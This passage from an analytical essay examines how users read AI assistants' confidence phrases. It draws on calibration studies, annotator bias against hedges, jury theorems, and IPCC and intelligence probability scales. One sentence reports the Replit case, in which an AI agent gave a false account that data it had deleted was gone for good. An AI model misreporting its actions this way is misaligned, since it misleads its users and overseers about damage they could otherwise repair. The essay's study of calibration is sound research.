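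Other signs cast doubt on how well the partners understood each other. Accuracy did not improve from one puzzle to the next. One person told the model to rotate a piece 90 degrees and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. Another asked "is that right?", and the model replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and moved on to the next instruction. When the board was hidden, pairs asked for clarification less often and made fewer corrections, although they had more reason to do both. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether mutual understanding was developing, and stress that their results apply only to GPT-4.1.

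Studies of other models give similar reasons for caution. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) notes that models readily pick up a partner's words, but that this can come from shared task vocabulary and stylistic habits. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which pairs of people and pairs of AI systems became more accurate over 50 rounds. Human-AI pairs did poorly, even when the researchers prompted the model to write more like a person.

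These tasks concern names for objects, but a user could try to form a similar pact about self-reports by telling an assistant to say "I'm sure" only when it is at least 90 percent certain. If the assistant kept to it, this user would read the phrase differently from other users, so successful grounding could reduce agreement among users. One-sided adaptation could increase agreement, because many people who separately adjust to one model's habits may end up reading it alike without having influenced the model or one another.

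A follow-up by the same team more closely resembles the signalling game. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of the puzzle task in which the AI chose the right piece about 36 percent of the time. Participants judged how confident the AI sounded and whether they would accept its choice. The table gives the results for four of the five groups.

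| Message participants saw | Apparent confidence (0–100) | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With a description of the chosen piece | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With a description, and hedges on some wrong choices only | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| With a description, and hedges where the model's own estimates showed high uncertainty | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% |

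The hedges lowered apparent confidence by almost the same amount in both groups that saw them, so people evidently read them in much the same way. But they were useful only when the researchers, who knew the answers, put them on wrong choices. When the model's own uncertainty determined where they went, 69 percent of the hedged choices were wrong, hardly more than the 64 percent of all choices, so these hedges carried little information. They also put people off right choices. People accepted 49 percent of the right choices that had a hedge, compared with 87 percent of the same choices without one.

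### Accounts from companies, the press and other users

Many people hear about AI before they use it, and some of what they hear is wrong. In the Replit case, for example, a news outlet repeated the agent's false claim that the deleted data was gone for good. People's ideas of what an assistant is could also affect how they read its self-reports. Someone who thinks of it as a search engine may take "I'm sure" to mean that it found the answer somewhere, while someone who thinks of it as a wise friend may take it as a considered opinion.

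For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) collected such ideas by asking Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They gathered almost 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 common metaphors. The most popular were a tool and a brain, at about 10 percent each, followed by a search engine at 9 percent and an assistant at 8 percent. The American public was far from sharing a single account of AI. Based on the published counts, two randomly chosen people whose answers fitted one of the 20 metaphors would have the same one about 7 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if all 20 had been equally common.

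Over time, the share of metaphors that treated AI as human-like rose by 34 percent. Comparisons with a teacher or friend became more common, while comparisons with a computer or search engine declined. An automated score for how warm the metaphors were rose by 41 percent, and one for how competent they made AI sound fell by 8 percent. These last two percentages are hard to interpret because the scores run from −1 to 1, so a small change near zero can look large. Cheng and colleagues recruited a new sample each month, so they measured a change in the population's answers and can't tell whether anyone became more like their neighbours.

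Deliberate messages can change beliefs too. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch no video or a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far such models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions. The companion group gave higher ratings than the other groups for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). But they trusted the models' output less than the tool group did (4.31 against 4.77), so believing that an assistant has more of a mind doesn't necessarily make people more willing to accept what it tells them.

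The effect on beliefs appeared again nine months later in a second study of 604 new participants, who also answered factual questions with help from a fictional assistant. All the groups agreed with its answers about equally often, between 74 and 77 percent of the time, but people who had watched the machine video were less willing to accept self-contradictory answers. In the companion and tool groups, those who gave their ratings after using the answers rated the models' cognitive capacities lower than those who had only watched the video. This hints that first-hand experience can partly undo the effect of a message. Neither study asked people to interpret a confidence phrase, so it is still unclear how much such accounts affect the way people read self-reports.

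### How readers' preferences change the words

Readers also influence assistants, because developers train models to give replies that people prefer. People called annotators choose the better of two replies, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores new replies by how much people would probably like them.

*Relying on the Unreliable* found signs of a bias against hedges in several sets of annotators' choices. Hedges appeared in 5.02 percent of the rejected texts and 4.47 percent of the preferred ones. Annotators did not favour confident phrases, which were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95 against 2.72 percent). The bias against hedges was small, and some of it may be because hedged replies were worse in other ways.

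A reward model trained on such choices showed a much stronger preference. Its average scores were 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for confident phrases and −1.86 for hedges. The difference between two reward scores usually represents the log-odds that a person would prefer the higher-scoring reply. The gap of 5.89 between plain statements and hedges would then mean people prefer the plain reply more than 99 percent of the time, although annotators chose plain texts only about 9 percent more often than hedged ones. The two figures come from different kinds of text, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much training amplifies the bias. But older GPT and Llama models also hedged more than they expressed confidence before this stage of training, and expressed confidence more than they hedged afterwards.

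Such a change could mislead readers even if the assistant's answers stayed the same. Suppose that 30 of its 100 answers are wrong. It hedges 40 answers, 24 of them wrong, so only 6 of the 60 unhedged answers are wrong, and users learn that unhedged answers are right 90 percent of the time. Training then removes three-quarters of the hedges, regardless of whether the answers are right. Of the 10 answers still hedged, 6 are wrong, the same proportion as before. But 24 of the 90 unhedged answers are now wrong, so an unhedged answer is right only 73 percent of the time. Users who pay attention to the hedges will notice nothing unusual, because only their reading of unhedged answers is out of date.

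### When the model changes

Companies regularly replace the models behind their assistants, often without changing the product name. People know that a pact made with one person may not apply with another, but a user may not realise that the model is new. The same confidence figure can also mean something very different after a change. With the settings Li and Steyvers used, the AI was right about a quarter of the time when the overconfident scale showed 70 percent, and almost always when the standard scale did. No participant switched scales, but a user who moved from the overconfident scale to the standard one without knowing it would at first reject answers that were nearly always right.

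Marvin is the closest parallel in the experiments above, since its use of confident phrases improved after 20 rounds without any announcement. Players still made more mistakes than those who had never seen it overconfident, so they had kept part of what they had learned before the change. The experiment covered a single session and one simple improvement, so it can't show how long an old reading lasts in daily use. A better model could still cause problems for a while. *Relying on the Unreliable* cites work by Bansal and colleagues on the trade-off between an updated system's performance and its compatibility with what users already know.

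A model update could also reduce agreement among users. Experienced users might keep discounting "I'm sure" because the old model overused it, while new users take the phrase in its ordinary sense. The two groups would then read the same reply differently until the experienced users had seen enough answers from the new model to change their minds.

### Following readers over time

No published study appears to have tracked over months what the same users take an assistant's self-reports to mean. Several have tracked opinions of the assistant instead. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that perceived reliability rose. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found a chatbot more competent and useful with each session, whichever version they used. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that people's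 agreement with an AI in conversation rose from 23.0 to 28.5 percent over a month, while a measure of their independent thinking stayed at about 7 percent.

These results suggest that people often come to view an assistant more favourably as they use it, but the average can rise whether individual readings become more similar, become less similar or stay equally varied.

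## Whether agreement makes trust reliable

If the users of an assistant all come to read "I'm sure" the same way, it is tempting to conclude that they are right to trust it as much as they do. After all, many people have tried the assistant and reached the same view. The full argument needs several premises:

1. Users share a reading of the statement.
2. They arrived at this reading in ways that depend on how often the statement was true.
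3. The assistant makes the statement in the same circumstances each time.
4. Answers given in those circumstances are more likely to be right.
5. Therefore, trust based on the shared reading is reliable.

The conclusion is reasonable if all the premises hold, but it depends little on users agreeing. If an assistant says "I'm sure" consistently and is mostly right when it does, a user who learned from outcomes what the phrase means would have reliable trust, whatever anyone else thought. If a thousand users had learned its meaning from an advertisement, their agreement wouldn't make their trust reliable. Agreement can still be useful, because it removes one kind of error and is sometimes evidence that the users' interpretation is right.

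### How agreement affects error

The evidence in earlier sections weighs against the premise that users interpret self-reports the same way. Users vary widely in how they read the same phrase, and two people who both see "85%" may disagree about what it is a percentage of. Even if users did converge on one interpretation, how much more accurate they became would depend on which interpretation it was.

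Let rᵢ be one reader's reading of a phrase, r̄ the average reading, and f the true frequency, which is how often answers with that phrase are right. Each reader's error has two parts:

rᵢ − f = (rᵢ − r̄) + (r̄ − f).

Squaring both sides gives

(rᵢ − f)² = (rᵢ − r̄)² + 2(rᵢ − r̄)(r̄ − f) + (r̄ − f)².

If we average this over all the readers, the middle term disappears, because the readers' distances from their own average add up to zero. This leaves

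mean squared error = (r̄ − f)² + variance among readers.

Convergence removes the variance among readings, but it does not correct the gap between the average reading and the true frequency, and can widen that gap if the average moves. Variance here is the sum of squared distances from the average reading, divided by the number of readers.

Suppose five colleagues read "I'm sure" as 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and the true frequency is 0.60.

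| Readings | Squared gap between average and truth | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given, average 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.0200 | 0.0425 |
| All converge on 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| All converge on 0.95 | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.1225 |

The colleagues' error falls by nearly half if they converge on their average, but nearly triples if they adopt the most confident colleague's view. Any consensus between about 0.39 and 0.81 would have less error than their original, differing views.

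But a lower average error doesn't always lead to better decisions. Suppose mistakes are serious enough that the colleagues should act on an answer without checking it only if it has more than a 70 percent chance of being right. Since the true figure is 60 percent, they should all check. Before they converge, the two with the lowest readings do check and may warn the others about the mistakes they find, but once everyone settles on 75 percent, nobody checks.

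### When consensus is evidence

The colleagues in this example don't know the true frequency. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem that seems to support treating their agreement as evidence that they have found it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, the theorem concerns a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

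Suppose 11 users each judge whether the assistant is right at least 80 percent of the time when it says "I'm sure". If each has a 60 percent chance of judging correctly, the chance that at least six of them do is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11,

which is about 75 percent. (C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 11.) With 101 users, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. The votes are like tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth, and the weighting shows more clearly over many tosses.

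If each user has a 40 percent chance of being right, though, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 25 percent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 2 percent. So we need to know whether individuals tend to be right before we can judge how reliable a majority is. The readers who tried to identify which sentences mattered in a model's reasoning often agreed on a wrong one. Cultural consensus theory estimates a group's shared answer but doesn't show whether that answer is true.

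The assumption of independence is also doubtful, even for users who have never met, because users of one assistant share evidence, language and concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who don't influence one another can still make the same mistakes because of common causes like these.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show how shared evidence limits Condorcet's result. In one of their examples, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and every juror may reason well about the hair and still convict. In their model, the evidence has some chance of pointing to the truth, and each juror has a better than even chance of interpreting it as an ideal observer would. Adding jurors evens out mistakes of interpretation but can't correct for misleading evidence. As the jury grows, the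 majority's chance of being right therefore approaches only the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

To apply this to an assistant, suppose there is an 80 percent chance that what users see of it gives a fair picture, and each user interprets what they see correctly 70 percent of the time. A single user is right 62 percent of the time, including the times they misinterpret misleading evidence and happen to reach the right answer. The majority view among 11 users is right about 75 percent of the time, and among a million users it can't do better than 80 percent.

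Users can learn from outcomes, as the argument requires, and still easily be misled, because they never notice many of an assistant's mistakes. If 20 percent of the answers given with "I'm sure" are wrong, and users discover half of those mistakes, then users who count every other answer as right will conclude that the phrase is 90 percent reliable. With more experience, their estimates will converge on 90 percent, although the true figure is 80.

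Dietrich and List also suggest a way to think about independence. If you knew for certain that the defendant was guilty and then heard ten jurors vote "not guilty", you would suspect misleading evidence and expect the eleventh juror to make the same mistake. If the votes were independent, the first ten would not change what you expected of the eleventh. The same reasoning could apply to users. If learning that ten of them overestimate an assistant makes us expect the eleventh to do so too, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

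In the extreme case, all 11 users repeat what one reviewer wrote. If the reviewer has a 60 percent chance of being right, so does the whole group, and recruiting more people who repeat the review adds nothing. Most real cases are less extreme. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, everyone's errors have the same variance and every pair of people has the same correlation ρ between their errors. When their estimates are averaged, n people are worth

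n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.25, 11 people are worth about three, and no number of people is worth more than four. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, mentions research that found an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. If the managers' errors were as closely correlated, any number of them would be worth fewer than two independent forecasters.

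### Agreement through discussion

Users who share their judgments with each other become less independent, but they may also learn something. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), people made estimates over five rounds, some with information about others' answers and some without. Seeing the answers narrowed the range of estimates without improving the group's collective estimate. The truth also tended to be near the edge of the narrower range, so the group became a worse guide for outsiders. Participants nevertheless grew more confident as their estimates converged.

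Other researchers dispute how general this is. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, a 2015 reply to Lorenz and colleagues, cites earlier work by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which feedback, either as statistics or as arguments, improved accuracy. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* also describes the findings as conflicting, and its title suggests they may conflict because the effect depends on how the initial estimates are distributed. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how members of a group that is biased to begin with move towards the more common answers, so that their estimates bunch more tightly around the wrong value.

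The studies may conflict partly because they define accuracy differently. When people move towards a fixed average, their average individual error shrinks but the group's error stays the same. Both results are consistent with the formula above.

When colleagues discuss an assistant, what they tell one another affects how well they can judge it. A colleague who says, "I checked forty of its 'sure' answers and sixteen were wrong," gives the others evidence they can weigh for themselves. If she says only, "I'd give it 90 percent," they may adopt her conclusion without knowing whether it rests on forty checks or none.

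### Same phrase, different circumstances

Users' reading of a phrase can fail, even if they learned it from good evidence, when the assistant uses the phrase inconsistently. In the experiment with 13 models described earlier, a hedge could reflect quite different internal confidence on different kinds of question. Suppose "I'm sure" accompanies right answers 90 percent of the time on programming and 50 percent on tax law. If programmers and accountants all read it as 70 percent, they agree perfectly and their figure is right for an even mix of the two subjects. But everyone who asks about only one subject is 20 points off. Their mean squared error is 0.04, almost as high as that of the five scattered colleagues.

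In this case the two groups should disagree. Accurate readers must agree only when the true frequency is the same for all of them, so agreement between people who use an assistant for very different work can be a sign that at least some of them have misjudged it.

Consistent use isn't enough either, because an assistant that always says "sure" is consistent but, as in the signalling game, uninformative. Some recent models come close to this when asked to rate their own confidence. *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of how well models interpret life-science images, asked for ratings from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5 rated more than 96 percent of their answers 4 or 5. No model tested was right on more than 30 percent of its highly rated answers. A biologist who learned to read a 4 as "probably wrong" would be well calibrated but would still have little idea which answers to keep.

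### What models know and what readers gather

The premise that the assistant's wording corresponds to whether it is right therefore needs to be tested separately. In the most direct test, Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. All three models are now well behind the best. The researchers selected about 350 questions per model from a larger pool so that internal confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high.

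In the first experiment, 122 Americans each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and its default explanation, but not its internal confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. To calculate calibration error, the researchers sorted these estimates into bands, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more estimates. They measured discrimination with the score described earlier, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table's results for "matched" wording come from a second experiment.

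| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: readers, default wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination: model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination: readers, default wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
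| Discrimination: readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Steyvers and colleagues define the calibration gap as the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's. The gap was about 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mostly because people overestimated how often the models were right. For GPT-4o mini it was only 0.02.

The selection of questions may have made people look more overconfident than they are in ordinary use. GPT-4o mini was right on 85 percent of a broader sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63 percent of those in the experiment, so someone who expected its usual performance would have overestimated it here. This can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM 2 scored about the same on the selected questions as on the full set (50 and 51 percent), and its readers had the largest calibration error of all. The calibration figures may also understate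 individuals' errors, because the researchers pooled everyone's estimates, and one person's overestimate could cancel out another's underestimate in the same band.

The discrimination gap is the more worrying result. All three models had internal information that separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the default explanations could tell them apart only slightly better than chance. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better calibrated on it, and there was no good evidence that they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

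Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why the explanations conveyed so little. The first is that training on human preferences may favour convincing text. The second is that once a model has produced an answer, it tends to generate words that fit it, so the explanation comes out assertive even when the model's internal confidence was low.

The second experiment had 179 participants and varied the explanations. Each began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and was either long, short or just that opening and the answer. People's confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure", and with length. But the long explanations, typically about 60 to 120 words, didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the researchers' analysis favoured no difference.

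The wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's internal confidence, so the researchers also reanalyzed only the estimates where wording and confidence matched. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "I am not sure" when internal confidence was 0.65 or below and "I am sure" when it was above 0.75. As the table shows, both calibration and discrimination were better than with the default explanations. This gives some support to the argument from shared readings. Participants already knew from ordinary English that "I am sure" signals more confidence than "I am not sure", and that knowledge became useful once the wording reflected the model's confidence.

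But nobody in the study used an assistant with matched wording throughout, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best scores on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, discrimination was 0.649 and calibration error was 0.203, a little over half the improvement in the table. This average may understate the benefit, since it includes cut-offs that no designer would choose. Results were similar for a further 81 people who saw explanations that expressed doubt in more varied language.

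Steyvers and colleagues also measured agreement between participants by averaging each person's confidence for each of the nine kinds of explanation and correlating these averages between pairs of people. The mean correlation was 0.55 for both GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 0.34 for GPT-4o mini. Like the consistency measure described earlier, a correlation ignores differences in overall confidence. GPT-4o mini's readers agreed least, yet with matched wording they distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as GPT-3.5's readers did. This comparison is loose because the questions were different, but it doesn't suggest that closer agreement went with more reliable trust.

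More reliable trust from matched wording didn't make participants' answers more accurate either, because recognising a doubtful answer is of little use to someone who doesn't know a better one. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments had to answer the questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39 percent of the time. A user who can ask a pharmacist or look up the law is in a stronger position than these participants were.

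Newer studies also find that people can partly tell right answers from wrong ones. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, participants thought correct answers sounded more confident than false ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people rated their confidence in decisions they had made with AI advice. On a seven-point scale, group averages ranged from 5.80 to 5.86 when the advice was correct and from 5.59 to 5.76 when it was incorrect. This difference was small but statistically significant. The AI's level of certainty affected people's confidence more than whether its advice was right, and explanations made no significant difference.

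### The case for consistency

There is still a good argument for wanting users to read a phrase the same way, even if they are all wrong at first. The five colleagues had the largest error when they all read "I'm sure" as 0.95, but that error is also the easiest to correct. If the company knows how they read the phrase and that the answers are right 60 percent of the time, it can switch to a phrase that they all read as 0.60, reducing the mean squared error from 0.1225 to zero. If their readings had stayed scattered, a milder phrase that lowered each reading by 0.15 would have corrected the average but left a mean squared error of 0.02, because no single phrase could have suited all of them.

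A correction of this kind changes how much people trust the answers overall, but it can't help them tell good answers from bad. If every reading falls by the same amount, the order of the readings stays the same and so does discrimination. Suppose we count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A user who correctly reads "I'm sure" as 0.60 still has an expected squared error of 0.24 on each answer:

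0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24.

To reduce this error, the assistant has to separate the answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. If it said "I'm sure" with half of its answers and was right on 90 percent of them, and said "I'm not sure" with the other half and was right on 30 percent, a user who took the phrases to mean 90 and 30 percent would have an expected error of 0.15. Matched wording likewise improved discrimination in Steyvers and colleagues' data because it gave readers information that the default explanations had left out.

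The bias also has to be stable. Steyvers and colleagues' results on length suggest that people will read the same phrase as more confident in a long reply than in a short one, so a correction that works for short replies may be too weak for long ones. The bias could also vary by subject. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people were sceptical of the medical answers whichever confidence or source indicator they saw. A milder phrase that stops people trusting gardening answers too much might make them too doubtful of medical ones. Some users may also have learned from experience to discount "I'm sure". If they discount its milder replacement as well, they could end up trusting the assistant too little.

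Before changing the assistant's wording, a company would therefore need to compare users' average estimate of its accuracy with its actual accuracy, separately for different subjects, reply lengths and model versions. If users overestimated accuracy by 35 percentage points on trivia and 5 on medicine, lowering every estimate by 20 points would leave them 15 points too high on trivia and 15 too low on medicine.

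## What has been tried to make readings both shared and accurate

Scientific bodies and governments were trying to get people to interpret words such as "likely" in the same way long before AI assistants used them. AI researchers have since begun training models to choose these words more carefully, and companies could also do more to help users interpret them. Any of these remedies might make readers' interpretations more consistent, more accurate, or both, but most of the experiments have measured only consistency.

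### Two official vocabularies

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarises climate research for governments. For the scientists who write its reports, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, defined seven terms by the probabilities they cover. US intelligence analysts have a similar scale, Directive 203, which appears in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies.)

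| IPCC term | IPCC range | Directive 203 term | Directive 203 range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

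An intelligence analyst should call an event with an estimated 60 percent chance "likely", while an IPCC author should call it "about as likely as not". At 85 percent, the analyst should write "very likely" and the IPCC author "likely". Even a reader who had learned one scale perfectly would misread documents that use the other.

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95 percent chance is both "likely" and "very likely". *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) points out that readers can't easily tell whether "likely" stops where "very likely" begins or, as the IPCC intends, runs to 100 percent. The ranges in Directive 203 meet only at their edges.

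Both vocabularies separate the chance of an event from the writer's confidence in the evidence. IPCC authors can state their confidence on a scale from "very low" to "very high", which readers are not supposed to treat as a probability. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence. An assistant that says "I'm 85% confident" does not separate the two. But extra scales are harder to use. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* reports criticism that IPCC authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

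A fixed vocabulary also doesn't improve the estimates that the words express. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn author teams that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own estimates before the group discussion.

### Do readers follow the definitions?

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 people from an American university community 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the report's authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, another could also open the table of definitions at any time, and two more saw a range of percentages printed beside each term. The results below combine the first two groups and, separately, the last two.

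| Term | IPCC range | Median reading, no range in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Printing the range moved the medians in the intended direction, and people's best estimates fell outside the IPCC's range 41 percent of the time instead of 53 percent. That is still high for people who had the range in front of them. Some sentences may have confused them, such as one that described it as very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". However, Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

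People also became less vague. The gap between the lowest and highest probability that a typical person thought "very likely" could mean shrank from 26 to 16 points. One of the two groups given printed ranges saw narrower ranges than the IPCC's. That group's best estimates were closer together than the other group's, but not significantly more consistent with the IPCC's definitions.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, readers interpreted the IPCC's statements as probabilities closer to 50 percent than intended. Printing numerical ranges with the statements reduced this problem and made readings more similar across languages. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the ranges doubled the rate of consistent readings for the most extreme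 words.

Wintle and colleagues tested Directive 203 on 924 people, about half of them Australian. Participants read eight statements from US intelligence reports and gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability each author meant. The researchers scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the participant's range and the official one by the total span of the two. For example, if a participant took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent and the official range is 5 to 20 percent, the ranges share 10 points out of 19, a score of 53 percent.

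| How participants could see the definitions | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| Table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up when the cursor is over the term | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the term | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the participants who had the link or the pop-up ever used it. Among those who did, the overlap rose to 44 percent for the link and 49 percent for the pop-up. These people may already have been more careful readers, so the definitions might not explain all of the increase. Even so, their overlap was well below that of the group that saw the numbers in brackets. Even an excellent glossary of confidence phrases from an assistant's maker could therefore change very little, because most users would never open it.

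The brackets also reduced the differences between readers, especially for "very likely" and "very unlikely". Readers still agreed less on the negative terms. Over the whole experiment, their best estimates had a standard deviation of about 21 points for the two "unlikely" terms and 13 for the two "likely" ones. An assistant would probably be better understood if it called an answer "likely to be right" rather than "unlikely to be wrong".

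Part of the success of brackets has a simpler explanation. The researchers asked what the authors meant, and the sentence contained the answer, so participants could score perfectly by copying it. High scores show that participants noticed the range and accepted it as the authors' meaning, but not that they would use the same figure when deciding whether to act.

### Words, numbers or both

Words for probability may be unnecessary when a forecast gives numbers. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) told 1,202 people in Canada and the United States about an imaginary crisis in which 1,000 displaced civilians were in danger. Participants then read an analyst's forecast of the chance that half of the civilians would survive, or that half would die. The forecast used a word from NATO's five-term scale, a numerical range such as 60 to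 90 percent, or both. People's readings matched the official scale more closely when they saw numbers, but adding the word to the number did not improve agreement further.

Mandel and Irwin also cite an experiment by Knapp and co-workers on the side effects of a cancer treatment. Patients' leaflets often describe a side effect as "common" and add that it affects up to 1 in 10 people. Participants overestimated the risk when they saw only the number, but they overestimated it by far more when the word was included. The ordinary sense of "common" may have raised their estimates.

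Organisations tend to keep using words for probabilities anyway. People prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers, according to research reviewed by Mandel and Irwin. In an eight-year trial described by Wintle and colleagues, a Canadian intelligence unit printed a figure such as "1/10" after each probability term. Analysts resisted at first because they thought numbers would make their judgments look like scientific measurements, but they got used to the practice.

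That worry is more serious for an assistant, because a percentage on a screen looks like a measurement, and people interviewed by Warren and colleagues disagreed about what it measured. Printing "80–95%" would make clear how large a chance "very likely" stands for, but users could still disagree about what it is a chance of.

### Definitions taken from readers

An organisation can fit its scale to how readers already understand the terms, instead of teaching them an official scale. Wintle and colleagues asked 809 people what each term in Directive 203 meant to them when it wasn't part of a sentence. One of their methods sets the boundary between neighbouring terms at the number people are equally likely to give for either. For example, if people give 48 percent as often for "unlikely" as for "roughly even chance", the range for "unlikely" ends at 48 percent.

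Budescu describes a test of such a scale for climate reports. Researchers derived the boundaries from American answers and applied them to British and Australian readings of the IPCC sentences. About 40 percent of those readings were consistent with the new scale, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's own. This is an improvement for a writer who adopts the new definitions, but readers disagreed with each other as much as before, because the researchers were rescoring answers they had already collected.

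These experiments measure whether readers understood the authors, who may be wrong. None compares readings with how often the events happened. If an assistant's "very likely" answers are right only 60 percent of the time, printing "80–95%" after the phrase would probably mislead users, even if they then agreed closely on what it meant.

A company can test an assistant on thousands of questions with known answers and print the range that the results support, whereas a climate panel may wait decades to learn whether a forecast was right.

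### Training a model to use average human meanings

A company can also leave the words undefined and train the assistant to use them as people already do. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, using a table based on earlier research into the average probabilities people attach to hedges.

| Model's confidence in a claim | Hedge |
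|---|---|
| 0–10% | Impossible |
| 10–20% | Almost impossible |
| 20–30% | Unlikely |
| 30–40% | Somewhat doubtful |
| 40–55% | Possible |
| 55–70% | Likely |
| 70–80% | Quite likely |
| 80–90% | Very likely |
| 90–100% | Certain |

The researchers create training examples in five steps:

1. They draw an answer from the model at random, according to the model's own probabilities.
2. They split the answer into separate claims.
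3. They estimate the model's confidence in each claim as the share of its other answers to the same question that do not contradict the claim.
4. They look up the hedge for that confidence. In the more successful version of the method, a second model then works it into the sentence.
5. They join the hedged claims into a new answer.

For instance, if the model answers a question ten times and one answer is compatible with seven of the other nine, that answer's confidence is 7/9, or 78 percent, and its hedge is "quite likely". The researchers drew ten answers to each of 5,654 trivia questions and trained the model further on the hedged versions. After training, the model hedges without answering the question ten times.

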